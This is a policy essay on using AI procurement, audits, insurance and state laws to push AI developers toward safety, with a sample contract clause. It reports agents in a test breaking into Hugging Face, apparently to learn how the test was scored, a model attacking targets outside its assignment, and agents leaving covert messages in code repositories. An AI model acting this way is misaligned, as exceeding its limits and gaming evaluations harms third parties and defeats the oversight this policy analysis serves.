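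## Could buyers require AI safety?

FIPS 140 benefited from technology that changed slowly and tests that gave definite answers, but buyers of AI models have neither. Several groups still want governments, and in some cases private customers, to use their purchasing power to make AI developers more careful.

### The proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments require an independent audit before they buy AI services for high-stakes work such as health and defence. Each government would specify which risks the auditor must examine, how thoroughly, and what accreditation the auditor needs. Governments would also require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI-related harm. Some of the 48 authors work for organizations that test or insure AI and would gain customers from such rules.

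*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests the Pentagon's CMMC programme as a model for AI purchasing standards. The model looks less promising now that the Pentagon has suspended the outside assessments, and CMMC doesn't cover how a supplier's products behave. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement "the first line of defense for responsible AI in the public sector".

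California has begun with a milder measure. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 March, gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations, but the order doesn't call for an outside test. Its list of harms isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks.

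The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in auditing, incident reporting and risk transparency. But it exempts state procurement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), so states could still set such terms when they buy AI.

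Among private buyers, insurers may matter most. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others sell special cover for it. If businesses knew which losses they would have to bear themselves, they would have a financial reason to prefer audited models. A bank might pay a lower premium, for example, if its customer-service chatbot ran on an audited model. An insurer sets terms for many customers, so it could have more influence than any single bank.

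### A sample clause

The case for using purchases this way depends on six premises:

1. The buyer matters enough to the developer.
2. Someone can test for the property the buyer wants.
3. The tests keep pace with updates to the model.
4. The checker is independent.
5. The buyer will refuse a product that fails.
6. The buyer wants safety more than unrestricted use.

To see how well they hold, take an invented clause that an agency or a bank might put in a contract:

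- **Outside testing:** before the buyer uses a model, a tester chosen by the buyer examines whether it can substantially help someone to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.
- **Network access:** AI agents may connect only to addresses on an approved list. Software outside the model enforces the list and records every attempt to connect elsewhere.
- **Incident reports:** the developer tells the buyer within 72 hours if one of its agents gets into a system without permission, whether at a customer's site or in the developer's own laboratory.

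### What the government's business is worth

The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200m. The table shows how much a contract of that size would matter to a large developer if the Pentagon spent the full amount in one year. Annualized revenue is recent sales projected over a whole year.

| Developer | Annualized revenue | Source | $200m as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $20bn | Its chief financial officer, reported by Sherwood News | Under 1% |
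| Anthropic, July 2026 | Over $65bn | Unconfirmed; Reuters, citing one source | About 0.3% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Near $70bn | Unconfirmed; Axios, citing unnamed sources | About 0.3% |

The share stays below 1% even if the two unconfirmed figures are twice the true ones. GSA's cheapest offers bring in almost nothing from civilian agencies. At Perplexity's price of $0.25 per agency, sales to a thousand agencies would bring in $250.

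Even a small share of revenue can be worth having, so the first premise may still hold. If outside testing costs $5m, a developer would probably pay that to keep a $200m contract, however much it earned elsewhere.

It's different if the buyer wants the developer to delay a release. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%. On revenue of $65bn, a month's delay would cost about $540m in sales, more than twice the contract's ceiling. Trump's June 2026 executive order asks for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). This access may cost little if testers can work while the developer prepares the release, but otherwise few purchase contracts would cover the lost sales.

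The buyer could avoid this problem by delaying only its own use. But the developer would then release the model to other customers on schedule, before the tester had finished examining it.

Governments also have influence beyond the value of their contracts. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that the major developers already supply the federal government, want more of its business, and saw what happened to Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's sales to defence contractors were also at stake. A failed government test could also frighten commercial customers and investors. Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and almost a third of its filing concerned the risks its models could pose, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

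Private customers supply nearly all the revenue, but each has little influence. A bank that spent $20m a year with Anthropic would account for about 0.03% of its reported sales. To have more, banks would have to agree on common terms, or their insurers would have to impose them.

So the first premise holds for the cheaper parts of the sample clause. A developer could accept network limits and incident reports for a contract of this size, and probably testing too, if it doesn't delay the developer's other sales.

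### What the tests can find

Vendors probably can't certify how their AI will behave, according to a column in Industry Insider, which covers technology sales to governments. The column gives the example of bias, which depends on the data a department uses and how it sets up the tool. The column compares asking for such a certificate to asking a carmaker to promise that drivers won't crash.

This is a good objection to California's planned attestations on bias. It is weaker against a test for dangerous capabilities, because whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen depends much less on which agency bought it. In the column's terms, such a test is closer to a crash test. But a crash test follows a fixed procedure, whereas a tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model may have asked badly. Saltzer and Schroeder faced the same difficulty in proving a negative.

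Chance also affects the result. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cybersecurity filters switched off. The model carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

If a tester ran the experiment ten times with each model, and the runs were independent, the chance of never seeing the attack would be about 3% for Astra and 52% for the earlier model. With 50 runs, the chance of missing it in the earlier model would fall to about 4%. A buyer therefore needs to specify the number of runs and the attack rate that counts as a failure. A clause that only requires a model to be "tested for cyberattacks" could let through one that attacks strangers once in 16 runs.

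Limits on network access should be easier to test, since a tester can check whether a connection to a forbidden address succeeds, but finding every way out is difficult. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

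The incident casts doubt on both kinds of test. One of the most experienced developers had failed to isolate its agents, and agents that learn how the scoring works may get results that don't reflect how they behave elsewhere. For the sample clause, the tester should therefore try to break out of the network as well as read the list of approved addresses. Even an agent limited to approved addresses may have a way out. If it is allowed to post to a code repository, it can leave messages there for other agents, using the repository much like the covert channels that worried the Orange Book's evaluators.

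An incident report requires no laboratory test, but if a developer reports no incidents, the buyer can't easily tell whether none occurred or the developer missed them. Connection records would help the buyer check for incidents involving agents on its own network. The buyer would mostly have to trust the developer about incidents inside the developer's laboratory.

### Keeping up with updates

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". The developer may change the model, its filters or the tools it can use. If a full outside test takes four weeks and the developer issues an update every three, the developer will have replaced the tested version before the results are ready.

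Under one proposal, each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when one of them changes. Automated checks would monitor the parts that change fastest, auditors would examine slower-changing matters such as management less often, and a major release or serious incident would trigger a new review. This is better than a fixed certificate, but somebody must still decide which changes matter, and the developer will usually know about a change first.

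Requiring AI safety is harder when the seller didn't build the model. Legal 500 notes that a contractor that builds on another company's model may depend on that company to learn about changes and incidents. A bank that buys a fraud-detection agent from a small software firm could easily be two contracts away from the developer, and the sample clause would have to appear in both.

The buyer could insist on keeping the tested version for a few months, but it would then have to wait for security fixes too. Customers faced the same dilemma under FIPS 140.

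Of the three terms, outside testing goes out of date fastest, because each result applies to one version of the model with one set of filters. The network limits can keep working through many updates, since software outside the model enforces them, although a more capable model may find a way out that an older one missed. The duty to report incidents doesn't depend on the model's version.

### Choosing and paying the checker

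If a developer chooses its tester, it can look for a lenient one, as vendors could under the Common Criteria. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

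The sample clause takes a simpler approach by having the buyer choose the tester. That could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office to which developers can already voluntarily submit models before release. The think tank Third Way argues in *Check Before Launch* that CAISI's $15m budget is too small to assess models reliably. At the invented price of $5m per test, the whole budget would pay for three. Agencies could charge developers a fixed fee and pay the tester themselves, so that a developer couldn't reward a lenient result.

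Even a well-funded tester has to rely partly on what the developer provides. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits, and the best current practice reaches only the first. They consider the top two not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Nobody could currently meet a purchase clause that required that certainty.

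A government tester may not be independent either. CAISI has no sales to protect, but officials who have promised to deploy a model quickly may press it to pass the model. Publishing the test method and overall result would make that harder, though testers would have to keep some details of the test secret to stop developers from training models to pass it.

### Refusing a failing product

The history of Microsoft's GCC High suggests that an agency is much more likely to refuse a product before its staff depend on it. GSA's very cheap offers make it harder to refuse one in time, because they remove the budget decision that might have slowed adoption. Thousands of employees may be using the model every day by the time a tester finds a problem.

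One answer is that AI models are easier to replace than email systems. An office that uses a chatbot to summarize documents can switch to a rival in days, but an agency that has built its benefits system around one company's AI agents can't switch that quickly unless it has kept a second model working alongside the first.

A worse problem arises if every leading model fails. Only a few developers work at the frontier, and an agency that refused all of them would fall behind on work that matters to the public. Developers would know that officials faced heavy pressure to grant exceptions.

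A smaller penalty would be more credible. Under the sample clause, a model that failed the cyberattack test could still summarize documents but couldn't run as an agent with network access. The agency would lose some of the benefit and the developer some of the sale, but neither could claim that enforcing the clause would leave the agency without AI. Similarly, if a developer reported an incident late, the buyer could suspend the developer's agents until it received an explanation for the delay.

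### What the buyer wants

All of this depends on the government wanting the safeguards, and the ban on refusals in GSA's March draft suggested that it doesn't always. The digital rights group EFF called it "misguided, at best" to limit the safeguards a company thinks necessary, given public concern about AI safety. A government with enough influence to demand more safeguards can also demand fewer, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

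Other governments may want different things. Newsom's order tells California's chief information security officer to review new federal designations of companies as supply-chain risks. If the officer finds a designation improper, the state will help its departments keep buying from that company. *Executive Order N-5-26*, an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, describes AI vendors as caught between competing federal and state regimes. A developer could respond by selling the Pentagon a version with fewer refusals and California a version with more safeguards.

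But a buyer that dislikes refusals may still want other safety measures. The Pentagon may want a model that never declines an order and still want to know if the model's agents have broken into another company. It also has an interest in keeping agents off networks they aren't authorized to use. The network limits and incident reports in the sample clause protect the buyer, so military and commercial buyers could both want them.

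Tests for dangerous capabilities mostly protect people other than the buyer. If a criminal uses a public chatbot to help build a weapon, the victims probably won't include the bank that bought the same model to answer customers' questions. The bank therefore has little reason to pay for the test or wait for its result. A government should care more, since it is responsible for the public's safety, but its purchasing officials may not treat that as part of their job. The military may even want a model that is good at cyberattacks. It would then make more sense to test what the public version, with its filters on, will do for a stranger than to reject the model for being capable.

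The best argument for requiring developers to carry AI insurance is that their insurers might also care about safety, if victims could make the developers pay. But Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, so it may be least useful for the risks that could cause the most harm.

### Models that nobody buys

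Some developers don't sell to governments, and some put little effort into selling to anyone. Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a company that may not prioritize outside customers at all. A buyer can't pressure such a company by withholding a contract.

Purchasing also has little influence over models that a developer uses only in its own laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own evaluation, so an agency's limits on network access wouldn't have applied to them. The sample clause would have required OpenAI to report the attack to its customers, but only afterwards. A buyer could demand an audit of the whole company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but the buyer would need more leverage because such an audit is much more demanding for the developer than a test of one product.

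A law can reach further than purchasing rules. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Illinois Senate passed an AI safety bill by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026 and the House passed it by 110 to 0. The governor signed it on 6 July, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed that September also provides for outside checks, but it is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding".

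The table compares them with the sample clause. The Illinois column is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and Latham & Watkins' account of the penalties, and the last column is based on Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

| | Sample clause | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that sell to the buyer | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500m | Nobody; six companies signed |
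| Models used only in the laboratory | Incident reports only | Risk plans and regular summaries to the state | The company monitors models during training |
| Who checks | A tester the buyer chooses | An auditor the developer hires, with no financial interest in it | An outside auditor or evaluator; no common one |
| What they check | What the model can do and where its agents can connect | Whether the developer follows the law and has adequate internal controls | Whether the company's controls and monitoring work |
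| Penalty for failure | A lost sale or restricted use | Up to $1m, then up to $3m | None in law |

Illinois's audits will begin in 2028. A developer may not tie its auditor's pay to the result, which removes the most direct incentive to pass everyone, but the developer still chooses the auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

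The audit checks compliance, but much of that consists of following a safety plan that the developer writes itself. The law lists subjects the plan must cover, such as dangerous capabilities and the risks of internal use, but lets the developer set its own thresholds. A company with a modest plan could pass easily, as a vendor with modest claims could under the Common Criteria.

The law also defines incidents narrowly. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours, but most categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1bn in property damage. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into a company's servers but hurt nobody, whereas the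 sample clause would cover it.

The penalties are small too. At Anthropic's reported revenue, $3m is less than half an hour's sales. Losing a $200m contract would cost much more, so a purchaser could have more financial influence over its own suppliers than Illinois has. But Illinois can also require compliance from large developers that don't want government contracts. That power could be temporary, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced would block new state duties on audits and incident reports. Trahan has since proposed a version that would let stricter state laws survive, but its full text hadn't appeared by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

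The accord covers some things that would be hard to require in a purchase contract. Its signatories agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats during training, to stop models from hacking into systems, and to make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. But the accord specifies no single testing method, and a company that ignores it mainly risks embarrassment.

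Some groups want the federal government to go further than any of these. Third Way proposes compulsory testing before release and a ban on releasing models that fail, because developers can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. Godoy (2026) reported in May that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants CAISI to develop mandatory requirements and a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them. Its proposal would cover companies that spend at least $100m a year on computing to train frontier models, even if they sell nothing.

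Buyers could also use Illinois's law without waiting for Congress. From 2028, large developers will have to publish a redacted copy of each audit report. An agency or a bank could require bidders to provide the full report, and the developer would already have paid for the audit.
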